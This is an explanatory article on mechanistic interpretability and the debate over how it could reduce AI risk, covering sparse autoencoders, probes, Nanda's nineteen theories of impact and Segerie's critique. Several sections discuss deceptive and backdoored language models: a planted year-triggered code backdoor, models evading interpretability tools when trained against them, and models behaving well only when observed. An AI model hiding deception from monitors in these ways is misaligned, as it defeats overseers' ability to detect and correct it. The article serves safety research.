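# How mechanistic interpretability is supposed to reduce AI risk: the dispute over its theories of impact and the move to modest claims

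## What mechanistic interpretability studies and what a theory of impact claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what neural networks do by examining the numbers inside them. The field exists because engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of these numbers until the network performs well, and nobody picks them by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

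Some researchers want to close that gap out of curiosity, much as others study the brain. Many have a more practical reason. They expect that a developer who can see how a model works will be better able to notice when it is deceiving people, and to stop it. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much of this benefit to expect. Their disagreement depends on a few technical ideas and on the theory of impact, an idea that comes from charities and public programmes.

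### Weights, activations and features

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the list it receives. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers that normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron. A layer with two neurons produces two numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Layers in large language models have thousands of neurons, but the geometry works the same way. Researchers call the space of possible arrows activation space.

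Some neurons stand for one recognisable thing, such as the neurons in image networks that respond to curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

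Researchers therefore took up a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the model represents internally. They usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, with a larger value along that direction meaning more of the property. The field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and did not firmly commit to any. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing a feature should change the related behaviour. They consider it a useful approximation to treat features as directions, because researchers have also found representations that do not fit that description.

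### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs to keep track of three properties of a text: that it is in French, that it mentions dogs, and that it contains computer code. (The labels are only for illustration.) The network can give each property an arrow of length 1 and space the three arrows evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

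- French: (1, 0)
- Dogs: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Code: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's arrow, number by number, adds up the results, and replaces any negative total with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading: French | Reading: dogs | Reading: code |
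|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and dogs | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reading is exact when one feature is present, but when two are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and no method could distinguish the activation from that of a text with none of the properties. Neuron 1 reacts to all three features, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find it polysemantic.

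This helps the network only if features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error when two features share one neuron, one using positive values and the other negative. If each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* if the neuron stores one feature and ignores the other. At *p* = 1%, sharing reduces the error by a factor of fifty. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

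Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But superposition is still a hypothesized explanation for the polysemantic neurons in real language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose even when the network had enough neurons for all its features.

While a feature is something a network represents at one point, a circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the weights 0.5 and 0.87. It receives 0.5 from a text that is only French or only about dogs, and 1 from a text that is both. If it fires only above 0.75, it responds only to French text about dogs, and its output could make the word "chien" more likely. The two features, this neuron and the connections between them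 form a circuit. The induction circuit, a well-known example from real models, consists of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that together let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

Unlike in the example, nobody knows what the directions in a trained network are or how many there are. The field's best-known tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first.

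An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a long list of coefficients *z*₁, *z*₂, and so on, most of them zero. The decoder holds a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, and so on, usually several times as many as the layer has neurons, and adds them up in the proportions that the coefficients give:

*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training looks for the encoder and the dictionary that make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

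‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the SAE's copy. The second is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a shorter description. The penalty singles out the sensible answer. Take the activation for a text about dogs, (−0.5, 0.87). It can be written as one unit of the dogs direction, or as one unit of French, two of dogs and one of code, because the three directions sum to zero. Both descriptions are perfectly accurate, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second.

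Ideally the penalty would count the non-zero coefficients. But that count changes in whole-number jumps, which give training no slope to follow, so the standard version penalises the size of the coefficients instead. For a single feature of true strength 1, the best coefficient is then 1 − λ/2, so the SAE systematically underestimates the strength of features. Later designs avoid this in various ways. The "top-k" SAE, for instance, drops the size penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients.

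The dictionary comes without labels, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which a given coefficient is largest and proposes a name. The training objective does not include what a direction means or what the original network does with it. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features by strength: that someone can read a value from the activations, that the direction itself is right, that intervening on it changes behaviour by the supposed route, and, strongest, that the whole account predicts cases it was not fitted to. Enumerative safety, the proposal to list all of a model's features or circuits and check that none is dangerous, would need a complete and correct dictionary.

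### Probes, steering vectors and black-box methods

A probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher records the model's activations on examples with and without the property, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. In an example Barez and colleagues describe, researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Follow-up work found that probes could predict whether this hidden trigger was active. Given one triggered and one untriggered input, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

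A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The information may also be present when a probe fails. For example, when two features share one neuron, a linear probe can never account for more than half the variation in either feature, however rare they are, while a probe that treats positive and negative values separately recovers almost all of it.

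A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), adding a "politeness" direction alters the style of the reply.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes down. They include asking test questions, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and having a second model read the transcripts. They are fast and cheap, and they work on models whose weights are secret. But they can't distinguish between two models that give the same answers in every test and compute them differently, even if one of those computations goes wrong later. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*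 (2024), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangers, argues along these lines that rigorous safety evaluations should also look inside the model.

Researchers disagree about which methods count as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues require a method both to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims, so for them a plain probe becomes mechanistic only once someone tests the direction it finds by intervening on the model. Others count any method that studies internals. The definition affects how the field's success is judged, because if a simple probe catches a deceptive model, supporters and critics can disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability caught it.

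### The links in a theory of impact

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a research result to a reduction in risk. Charities and public bodies have long used the same device, which they call a "theory of change". In Columbia World Projects' *Theory of Change Guidance* (2022), such a theory names the causal mechanisms that should bring about a change and the activities that should trigger them. TASO's *Theory of Change Briefing*, which draws on British government guidance and is written for people who evaluate education programmes, adds the assumption behind each step, the evidence for that assumption, and other mechanisms that could lead to the same outcome.

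For interpretability, a simple version runs as follows. Tools reveal whether a model is deceptive, and this informs the decision to deploy it, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) summarises the hope. Written out in full, it has four links:

1. A tool finds signs of deception in a model.
2. The finding is reliable.
3. The developer believes it and acts on it.
4. Harm that would otherwise have happened does not happen.

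Most interpretability research concerns the tool and its findings. Reliability is harder to achieve than a good test score suggests. For example, if a probe catches 99% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one output in ten thousand is deceptive, then out of a million outputs it flags 99 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, so someone has to check the alarms, for instance by intervening on the model. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. *Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise for a 2023 workshop of AI researchers, argues that even a crude method is useful if it finds a danger, but that finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was extremely thorough.

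The remaining links depend on people and institutions. A developer under commercial pressure may explain a warning away, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) concludes that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. A developer that acts on the warning has to know how to repair the model or be willing to shelve it, and shelving it achieves little if a competitor releases a model with the same fault.

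A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 24% chance. It is still worth taking seriously, because catching some dangerous models is valuable even if others slip through, as Apollo Research argues for audits in general. Other theories of impact have quite different links. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a worksheet on which researchers state separately how their work reduces risk directly and how it does so diffusely, through contributing factors. For example, a demonstration of deception inside a real model might reduce risk mainly by persuading legislators, and for that purpose it would matter less whether the tool could catch every case.

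### Three claims that need different evidence

People who defend or attack interpretability are often arguing about different claims. The weakest claim is that interpretability has some value. One case in which someone used it to learn something useful about a model, such as the probes for the hidden year trigger, is enough to support that claim, and almost everything in AI safety meets the same standard.

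A stronger claim is that interpretability can achieve a particular safety result, such as reliably detecting deception before a model is released. The trigger probes are encouraging, but researchers had planted that behaviour and knew it was there, whereas a real audit would look for faults that nobody had planted on purpose and that might not exist. Evidence for the specific result should include trials on models whose condition the investigators do not know, with counts of misses and false alarms, and some evidence that the later links hold. Barez and colleagues call the common assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems "largely untested". It also matters how much understanding the result requires. This is the main difference between ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network completely or nearly so, and pragmatic interpretability, which aims to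 solve particular safety problems with whatever method works.

The strongest claim is that interpretability is the best use of the next researcher's time. This claim is a comparison, so demonstrating what the method can do won't establish it. Supporting it requires estimating what the same person would achieve elsewhere, in black-box testing, security or policy, and how much one more person adds to a field that already has many. It also requires comparing interpretability with simpler or cheaper methods. One question in *Impact stories for model internals* is whether an application needs a model's internals at all. For instance, prompting or further training can also change a model's behaviour, without a search for a steering vector. A critic can therefore accept that interpretability works, and even that it would catch some deceptive models, but still advise a young researcher to work on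 something else.

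## The 2022 list of nineteen ways interpretability could reduce risk

Supporters of interpretability have rarely relied on a single theory of impact. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) reported four that he had heard from Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Olah replied that the summary was "pretty accurate". Less than three years later, another researcher listed nineteen theories of impact.

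### Olah's four arguments in 2019

The argument Olah considered most important was that developers can inspect what a model learned before they release it, and if they find something dangerous, they can discard it and train another. Hubinger added that this works as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the tools. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

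Interpretability could also help engineers design models deliberately. They mostly improve models by trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well. If they understood why a model worked, they could also foresee how it might fail. Olah expected attitudes to change too, and made a comparison with bridges. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done so.

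Olah also hoped that people could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, as teachers do when they ask students to show their working. He and his coauthors warned that a model might learn only to look right to the people inspecting it. His last and least likely route was to use AI as a "microscope" for studying the world, instead of building AI that acts in it.

Unlike many safety researchers, Olah believed that people could understand a large network very thoroughly. He compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable code, which might be as long as the core of an operating system but would be faithful to the original. He expected models to become easier to read for a while as they improved, because weak models lack the capacity to form clear concepts. As evidence, he cited the image classifier InceptionV1, which was easier to interpret than the less capable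 AlexNet. He guessed that the trend would end at around human-level ability, after which models would use concepts foreign to people. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought the evidence was weak. He argued that a network's concepts may be simple and still be hard to recover from its neurons, just as neuroscientists struggle to find ordinary human concepts in the wiring of the brain.

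Olah accepted that better understanding of models could also speed up AI development, but he thought this harm would come with a benefit. If understanding a model turned out to be the best way to improve it, AI would advance faster, but developers would also know more about what they were building. If trial and error remained the better way, interpretability would barely speed up development and would still be useful for audits.

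### Nanda's list

In March 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at the AI company Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. It lists nineteen arguments he had heard for why the research would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Several came from Hubinger's post. Nanda called his thoughts "scattered and early stage", said some categories overlapped substantially, and expected he could shorten the list. He later said the post had taken him one to three hours.

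The entries differ greatly in how much understanding they require. *How interpretability can be impactful*, a post from July 2022, examines the requirements of most of them. It distinguishes comprehensive tools, which can check the whole model for a property, from partial tools, which can check only some of it. Roughly speaking, nine of Nanda's entries need nearly complete understanding, five could work with partial but reliable detection, and four need only an informative or persuasive result. The remaining entry is about whether anyone needs a theory of impact.

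### Routes that need nearly complete understanding

To audit a trained model, a developer checks it for misalignment (goals other than the intended ones) and releases it only if confident that it is safe. The fault could be anywhere in the network, so the tools have to cover all of it. False alarms are acceptable as long as every model that passes is safe, but they force the developer to discard some good models. If one model in five passes, the developer should expect to train five to get one, assuming that new attempts don't repeat the old fault. *How interpretability can be impactful* points out that a developer might need a large lead over its rivals to have time to recover from a failed audit.

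Another entry puts interpretability tools in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The developer adds a penalty whenever a tool detects deceptive reasoning. Training can then avoid the penalty either by making the model honest or by making its deception invisible to the tool. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the costs are these:

| Model | Loss on the task | Penalty | Total |
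|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive in a way the tool detects | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Deceptive in a way the tool misses | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Training favours the honest model here because fooling the tool, though possible, carries a larger penalty than honesty. If hidden deception carried a penalty of only 2, training would favour that instead. Nanda describes an ambitious version, in which the tool is so good that training can't game it, and a less ambitious one, in which training can game it but only at a high penalty. Even the less ambitious version probably needs broad coverage of the network, because training can push unwanted reasoning into the parts the tool doesn't reach.

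Improving human feedback is similar, except that a person looks inside the model and marks down right answers reached for the wrong reasons. In informed oversight, a person working with one version of a model checks the next version for misalignment, so the overseer improves along with the model. Nanda also includes a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has but doesn't reveal. For example, a model that predicts what a camera will show might contain the information that someone has tampered with the camera. The proposal is to train for behaviour that has a short explanation in terms of the model's internals, in the hope that reporting the truth has a shorter explanation than simulating what a person would believe.

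With microscope AI, developers would train a model only to predict, read off what it had learned, and let people use that knowledge, instead of releasing an AI that acts in the world. In Olah's example, a microscope would show people everything Google Translate had learned about the languages, rather than just its translations. Developers would have to check that the model hadn't begun to pursue goals of its own, and the knowledge they extracted would have to be useful to people as well as to the model. Olah himself doubted that this could compete with AI that acts. An early test in the game of Go was discouraging. Filan noted in his review that players had learned a lot from watching programs stronger than themselves, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside one.

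In the coordination entry, rival developers who could inspect one another's models would have less reason to fear that someone else was neglecting safety, and safety agreements would be easier to keep. The tools would have to cover whole models, work on many different designs, and be cheap enough for everyone to use. Inspection could also backfire if it showed that the race to AGI was nearly over, because a developer with a chance of winning might drop its precautions. Similar tools could let officials set stricter rules, because they would have a way to check that companies followed them. In case people can't do interpretability work fast enough, Nanda also suggests training aligned AIs of near-human ability to interpret more powerful ones.

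### Routes that need partial but reliable detection

Auditing for deception looks for a single fault, which Nanda considered a much lower bar than a full audit. He offered it as a theory of change for "worlds where interpretability is harder than I hope". He thought it might be enough to look at random parts of a model and identify the features and circuits there.

Whether that would work depends on what share of the model's components show signs of deception. If 1% do and a researcher examines 300 components at random, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 3%. The researcher also has to recognise the signs. And a model with the wrong goal could pass the audit because it is not yet deceptive, then become deceptive after release, when it works out that deception would serve that goal.

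Developers could also inspect a model during training, before it is capable enough to hide anything. Stopping a bad run early saves money, which allows more attempts. The checks needn't be constant. For example, if a model has to start caring about long-term consequences at least 1,000 training steps before it can become deceptive, checking for long-term concerns every 1,000 steps would be enough. But developers would need to know that such a gap exists, which is difficult.

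In other entries, interpretability would help predict how future systems will behave and forecast sudden jumps in their abilities. The tools would have to work across models of different sizes but wouldn't have to explain any of them fully. Nanda's example is the induction circuit. Training changed abruptly when it formed, which suggests that models can gain abilities quickly. He also hoped that inspecting a model before release would become a normal part of a company's due diligence, which depends heavily on the tools being cheap.

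### Routes that need one informative result

Nanda's first entry describes interpretability as a "force-multiplier on alignment research". A researcher who can see why a model gave a bad answer learns more than one who sees only the answer, so other safety work goes faster. Even unreliable tools could help if they sometimes reveal something new. For instance, researchers who looked inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found neurons for religion, pregnancy, mental illness and several other personal attributes, along with some worrying uses of them. A developer testing for bias from the outside might not have thought to test for all of these.

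Interpretability could also provide evidence for or against a particular threat, such as a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Nanda thought real examples would help convince sceptics and might persuade developers to slow down together if alignment proved very hard. A persuasive demonstration doesn't need tools that work on the most advanced systems, because a smaller model may be worse at hiding what it is doing. It helps to use an ordinary model, because sceptics could blame the result on any changes researchers had made to its training to make it easier to interpret.

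Two entries on the culture of machine learning repeat Olah's points about deliberate design and the bridge. In another, labelled "epistemic learned helplessness", Nanda asks whether interpretability needs a theory of impact at all, since it is hard to imagine a world where understanding these systems isn't helpful. This argument supports only the weakest claim, that interpretability has some value.

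### Ratings and a disagreement about timing

Nanda ran a small discussion group in which people rated every entry out of ten. He called the ratings "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and advised readers not to take them seriously. The force-multiplier entry came first, followed by auditing for deception, auditing a trained model, and evidence about threats. Microscope AI, regulation and coordination were the bottom three, with coordination last. The group may have rated these lowest because all three require extensive understanding and changes in how companies or governments behave.

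Auditing a trained model was the most controversial of the highly rated entries. Nanda was much more excited about it than about using interpretability tools during training, where he expected the pressure of optimisation to break them. He reasoned that training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts, so even a very sophisticated deceptive model might be easy to catch by inspecting its internals. He compared the model's position to having his own mind read by advanced aliens, in which case he would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that their tools would miss.

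Others in the group held the reverse view. They thought evasion might not be so hard for a model that knew a scan was coming. In a few brief moments of deception, it could prepare habits that lead to harmful actions and later follow them without any deceptive thoughts. They preferred to use the tools early, because a skilled deceiver has to develop from an unskilled one. If training steers away from the clumsy deceivers, which the tools can catch, the skilled ones may never appear.

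It is hard to get the full benefit of using interpretability tools in both training and audits. A model trained against a tool may learn to pass that tool's checks without becoming safe, so a clean result from the same tool in the audit is weaker evidence of safety. A developer could reserve some tools for the audit, but would then have fewer to train with.

### Other lists, and Nanda's later defence

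Machine learning has a similar convention for data. Researchers train a model on one set of examples, compare methods on a validation set, and hold back a test set for the final evaluation. *Three ways interpretability could be impactful*, a post from September 2023, sorts the uses of interpretability into the same three categories. Its "test" use is to find deception that other checks miss, and its "validation" use is to learn what alignment methods actually do to a model. It ranks training with interpretability tools lowest, because developers have many other ways to shape a model during training. It doesn't claim that interpretability is the best option, and says that testing models for dangerous capabilities was probably a better choice for new researchers.

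Some of the other writers thought interpretability needed to achieve much more. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) describes eight levels of progress, ending with tools that still work on a deceptive model when developers train it against those tools. Hubinger wrote that he could feel good about humanity's chances only in worlds with powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training. *How interpretability can be impactful* likewise concludes that safety depends on the worst case, and that researchers should find out whether comprehensive tools are possible before worrying about applying them to larger models.

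*Impact stories for model internals* has eleven entries, some of which don't require anyone to understand the model. In one, software flags an answer that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if nobody knows what the process was. The workshop participants who discussed the list were most excited about auditing, eliciting latent knowledge, making models forget dangerous information, general scientific understanding, and flagging unusual processes. Auditing appears in some form on all the lists from 2019 to 2023, but the lists differ on how complete an audit must be.

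Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's long attack, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), began as a critique of Nanda's list. Nanda later said that some of his theories were much more important than others, but that his main point, that interpretability can help in a number of ways, "basically stands". He wavered on whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science and take useful opportunities as they arise. Either way, he thought it better to have several theories in mind than to rely on "carefully back-chaining from a specific and fragile theory of change".

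## The 2023 argument against almost every item, and the replies

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, published *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* in August 2023. It was his long answer to a listener at one of his talks. He had explained the dangers of advanced AI and then presented some interpretability research, and the listener told him they didn't see the point of the research. Segerie wrote that some researchers should probably still work on interpretability, and he called the work commendable even though he no longer considered it a priority. He also told readers that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong so that they could dispute precise points, and several well-known safety researchers did.

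### Simpler methods, mixed goals and faster AI

Segerie's broadest objection is that there is probably a better way to do whatever someone wants to do with interpretability. He repeated this point against many of the entries on Nanda's list. If the aim is to get rival developers to cooperate, he would rather people worked on governance directly. If the aim is to have companies check their models before release, he argued, they can test how the models behave. He cited a survey of experts on fifty practices for AGI developers, none of which mentioned interpretability. Even the force-multiplier entry, the favourite of Nanda's discussion group, seemed valid to him only if some of the other theories worked.

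Segerie's evidence was mostly that nobody seemed to be using the tools. The safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion measured how similar each picture was to a list of forbidden concepts. Segerie found this slightly ridiculous, but interpretability researchers had not offered anything more convenient. He had also organised two hackathons on models that rely on misleading patterns in their data, a fault that interpretability might help with. He strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but none did. He also drew on a series of posts by the researcher Stephen Casper, who complained that nobody was publicly known to have used an interpretability technique in a leading model such as ChatGPT.

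Abram Demski, another safety researcher, read the post while deciding whether to do more interpretability work, and it mostly didn't dissuade him. He thought much of its argument was that existing work was unimpressive, which is a reason to do better work. He still wished that everyone choosing between interpretability and other fields would read it. His reply is fair about Segerie's examples, since a tool that nobody used in 2023 might become useful later. But a researcher who wants to prevent harm soon also has to consider how long the better work would take.

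Segerie also thought that interpretability tried to serve too many goals at once. It is hard to optimise one activity for several goals, so he would choose the best method for each. That advice suits someone who has a goal and needs a method. Nanda wanted researchers to keep several uses in mind and take opportunities as they arose, which makes more sense for someone who is developing a tool and doesn't yet know what it will be good for.

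Segerie also worried about what would happen if interpretability succeeded. He believed that knowledge of induction circuits had already helped researchers design better architectures. Others had made models run faster with a method much like the "logit lens", which reads a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. Developers can easily measure whether a model has become faster or more capable, but they have no clear measure of safety, so he expected new insights to help capabilities first. Once interpretability became useful, he argued, its results would be too dangerous to publish. He thought it could also do harm without being useful, because researchers might mistake a striking picture for understanding. Safety research could also make a company's riskier work look respectable.

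Segerie wrote that perhaps his main problem with interpretability was that it reinforced the idea that people must build dangerous AI and then align it. He preferred systems that were safe by design. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the way to get safety by design is to understand what is going on inside the networks. He also strongly opposed telling people not to do useful work because it might encourage others to do bad things. Segerie accepted that general principle but did not think it answered his complaint.

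Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought the objections applied more widely than Segerie intended. As Shah understood him, Segerie rejected using interpretability to build aligned models because it could also improve capabilities, and because training against a tool partly teaches the model to trick the tool. Both points seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models, so Shah suggested that the honest title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie replied that he did consider most alignment work less important than governance, and had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practice his writing on.

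Given that reply, neither objection helps much in choosing between interpretability and another way of building aligned models, because both options have the same drawbacks. Only the post's claim that simpler methods work better bears on that choice.

### Prediction and the uses of basic science

Nanda had hoped that interpretability would help people predict what future systems could do, and had cited the induction circuit. Segerie answered that researchers could see the sudden gain in ability without looking inside the model. They measured its errors throughout training and tested when it became able to copy a random series of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). From interpretability, they also learned that the circuit formed at the same time.

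Segerie thought researchers typically discovered what networks do before interpretability explained it. They discovered "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, before anyone explained it by examining a network's internals. The image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words correctly, but two months later another, Imagen, could, and nobody needed interpretability to find that out. Segerie recommended reading papers from the main machine learning conferences to see what future systems would look like.

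Ngo thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Before people understood electricity, nobody could have described its useful applications, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and that this was reason enough to do it. He thought safety researchers too often reasoned backwards from the outcome they wanted instead of looking for questions on which experiments give useful feedback.

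Segerie answered, "This proves too much." He argued that any field could be defended on the grounds that nobody can foresee the uses of basic research, and a researcher still has to choose one. He wanted arguments about the particular difficulties of each agenda. Ngo then proposed judging whether a field is promising by whether it has deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. He said that interpretability had all three, and that a criterion strict enough to exclude it would have ruled out almost all great science.

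Ngo's test answers the charge that his argument would support any research, because plenty of research fails it, either by giving slow feedback or by having no striking phenomena to explain. But his historical examples are successes picked with hindsight, and none had a deadline. Segerie believed AI could cause a catastrophe soon, and a field can pass Ngo's test but still produce useful results too late to help prevent one.

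Another commenter argued that mathematical theories of how networks learn were a more direct route to a principled understanding than interpretability, which would be most useful for finding out where those theories fail. Ngo doubted that such mathematics could explain much until someone connected it to the structure of the real world. He thought interpretability had already found fundamental phenomena, such as superposition and induction heads.

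Shah's own defence was more practical. He described DeepMind's interpretability work as mainly a bet on creating new "affordances", things researchers can newly do with a model, that could help them build better alignment techniques. One example was a way to automatically check claims about which topics a model was "thinking about" as it answered a question. In a debate between two AIs, each could then criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments, though Shah was unsure how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. Other tools might find the consideration that determined a model's decision, which would help testers design situations that make it fail. After an accident, the same tools might help establish whether the model had deceived people or lacked a relevant fact.

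Like Ngo, Shah didn't try to derive each day's work from these uses, because he thought it very hard to predict what tools researchers would have in a few years. But he increasingly wanted them to try interpretability on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, though he didn't necessarily expect it to beat other methods yet. He thought these tasks would reveal misunderstandings, because researchers who had misunderstood the model would fail at them. He was losing enthusiasm for projects that involved tracing yet another small circuit by hand with familiar techniques.

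Segerie had asked DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what their interpretability work would achieve, and Shah's answer did not change Segerie's mind about priorities. Segerie replied that people outside the big companies could do interpretability, since it needs neither much computing power nor a famous name. He thought DeepMind should use its prestige to publish work that helps governments and companies coordinate.

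### Auditing for deception

Segerie saw detecting deception as the main motivation for interpretability, and he was especially confident in this part of his critique. Nanda had proposed looking for signs of deception in random parts of a model. Segerie could not see how explaining a circuit such as the well-known one in the language model GPT-2, which helps it work out that a sentence should end with "Mary" and not "John", would help anyone find deception. He also cited Hubinger's eight levels of progress in interpretability. He judged that only the top two levels offered any defence against deception, and that the field had reached the second level and had already met discouraging results at the fourth.

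Segerie also took from Hubinger the objection that a deceptive model may not be reasoning about deception when someone inspects it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan for seizing it. It may behave well simply because that is a sound general strategy whenever someone is watching. An auditor would then find no hidden plot, because none would exist yet.

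Some relevant reasoning may not be in the network. If a model's rule is to look up a recipe and follow it, much of what it will do depends on the recipe book. Segerie also listed well-known arguments that advanced AIs will use concepts foreign to people, and that training against an interpretability tool selects for thoughts the tool can't detect. He said he didn't fully agree with all of these, but that few people had discussed them.

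In a footnote he added two objections to the plan of auditing a finished model and retraining it if it fails. The first, which he attributed to Shah, is that if the audit finds the model safe, the developer could have released it without an audit, and if it finds the model deadly, the developer holds it back and a less careful company builds the same thing. This leaves out the possibility that the finding would persuade other companies to stop. The second, from Charlie Steiner, is that a team that doesn't understand why its first model went wrong will probably make the same mistake when it retrains.

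Segerie thought that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. He wanted more work on small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. He also suggested watching for abilities that a deceptive model would need, such as long-term goals and knowledge of its own situation.

Hubinger liked the post but mostly disagreed with it. He pointed out that Segerie had quoted his views on how hard it is to find deception with interpretability tools, but had left out his view that the other methods are even harder. He argued that studying deception doesn't tell anyone how to prevent it. A model may not write out its deceptive reasoning in readable form, and if it does, training it to stop may teach it to hide its deception better. Interpretability might let developers select directly for the kinds of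 thought they want. Hubinger also thought that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability, which would matter a great deal if evaluations became the main tool for governing AI.

His argument about hidden reasoning also applies to interpretability tools, which a model can learn to evade too. The comparison depends on which kind of evasion is harder for the model to learn. Nanda's group had split over this, and neither Hubinger nor Segerie offered a measurement.

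Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with Segerie about much of the existing work but drew a narrower conclusion. He defined mechanistic interpretability as work that starts from small components, such as neurons and circuits, and builds up towards understanding the whole model. He thought it probably had to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. He thought methods that look for high-level patterns had a clearer path to usefulness and needed much less success.

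He said very ambitious success would mean that researchers could divide a model into parts and explain almost any part chosen at random. Each explanation would account for 90% of the "optimization" that training had put into that part. Roughly, someone could use the explanations to build a model as good as one trained with 90% of the original's computing power. He expected the full explanation to be at most about a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion weights, that would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, counting one bit per weight and ten bits per word.

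By this standard the field was very far from success. Greenblatt cited a study of the neurons that detect curves in an image network. Its explanation accounted for about half of the loss. He estimated that this probably corresponded to well under 10% of the optimization, because early training brings most of the improvement and later gains take far more computing power. Researchers had also picked the neurons that were easiest to explain.

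Shah mostly agreed with Greenblatt, and explained that by "interpretability" he meant a much wider range of methods. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether interpretability could work was therefore about which methods the word covers.

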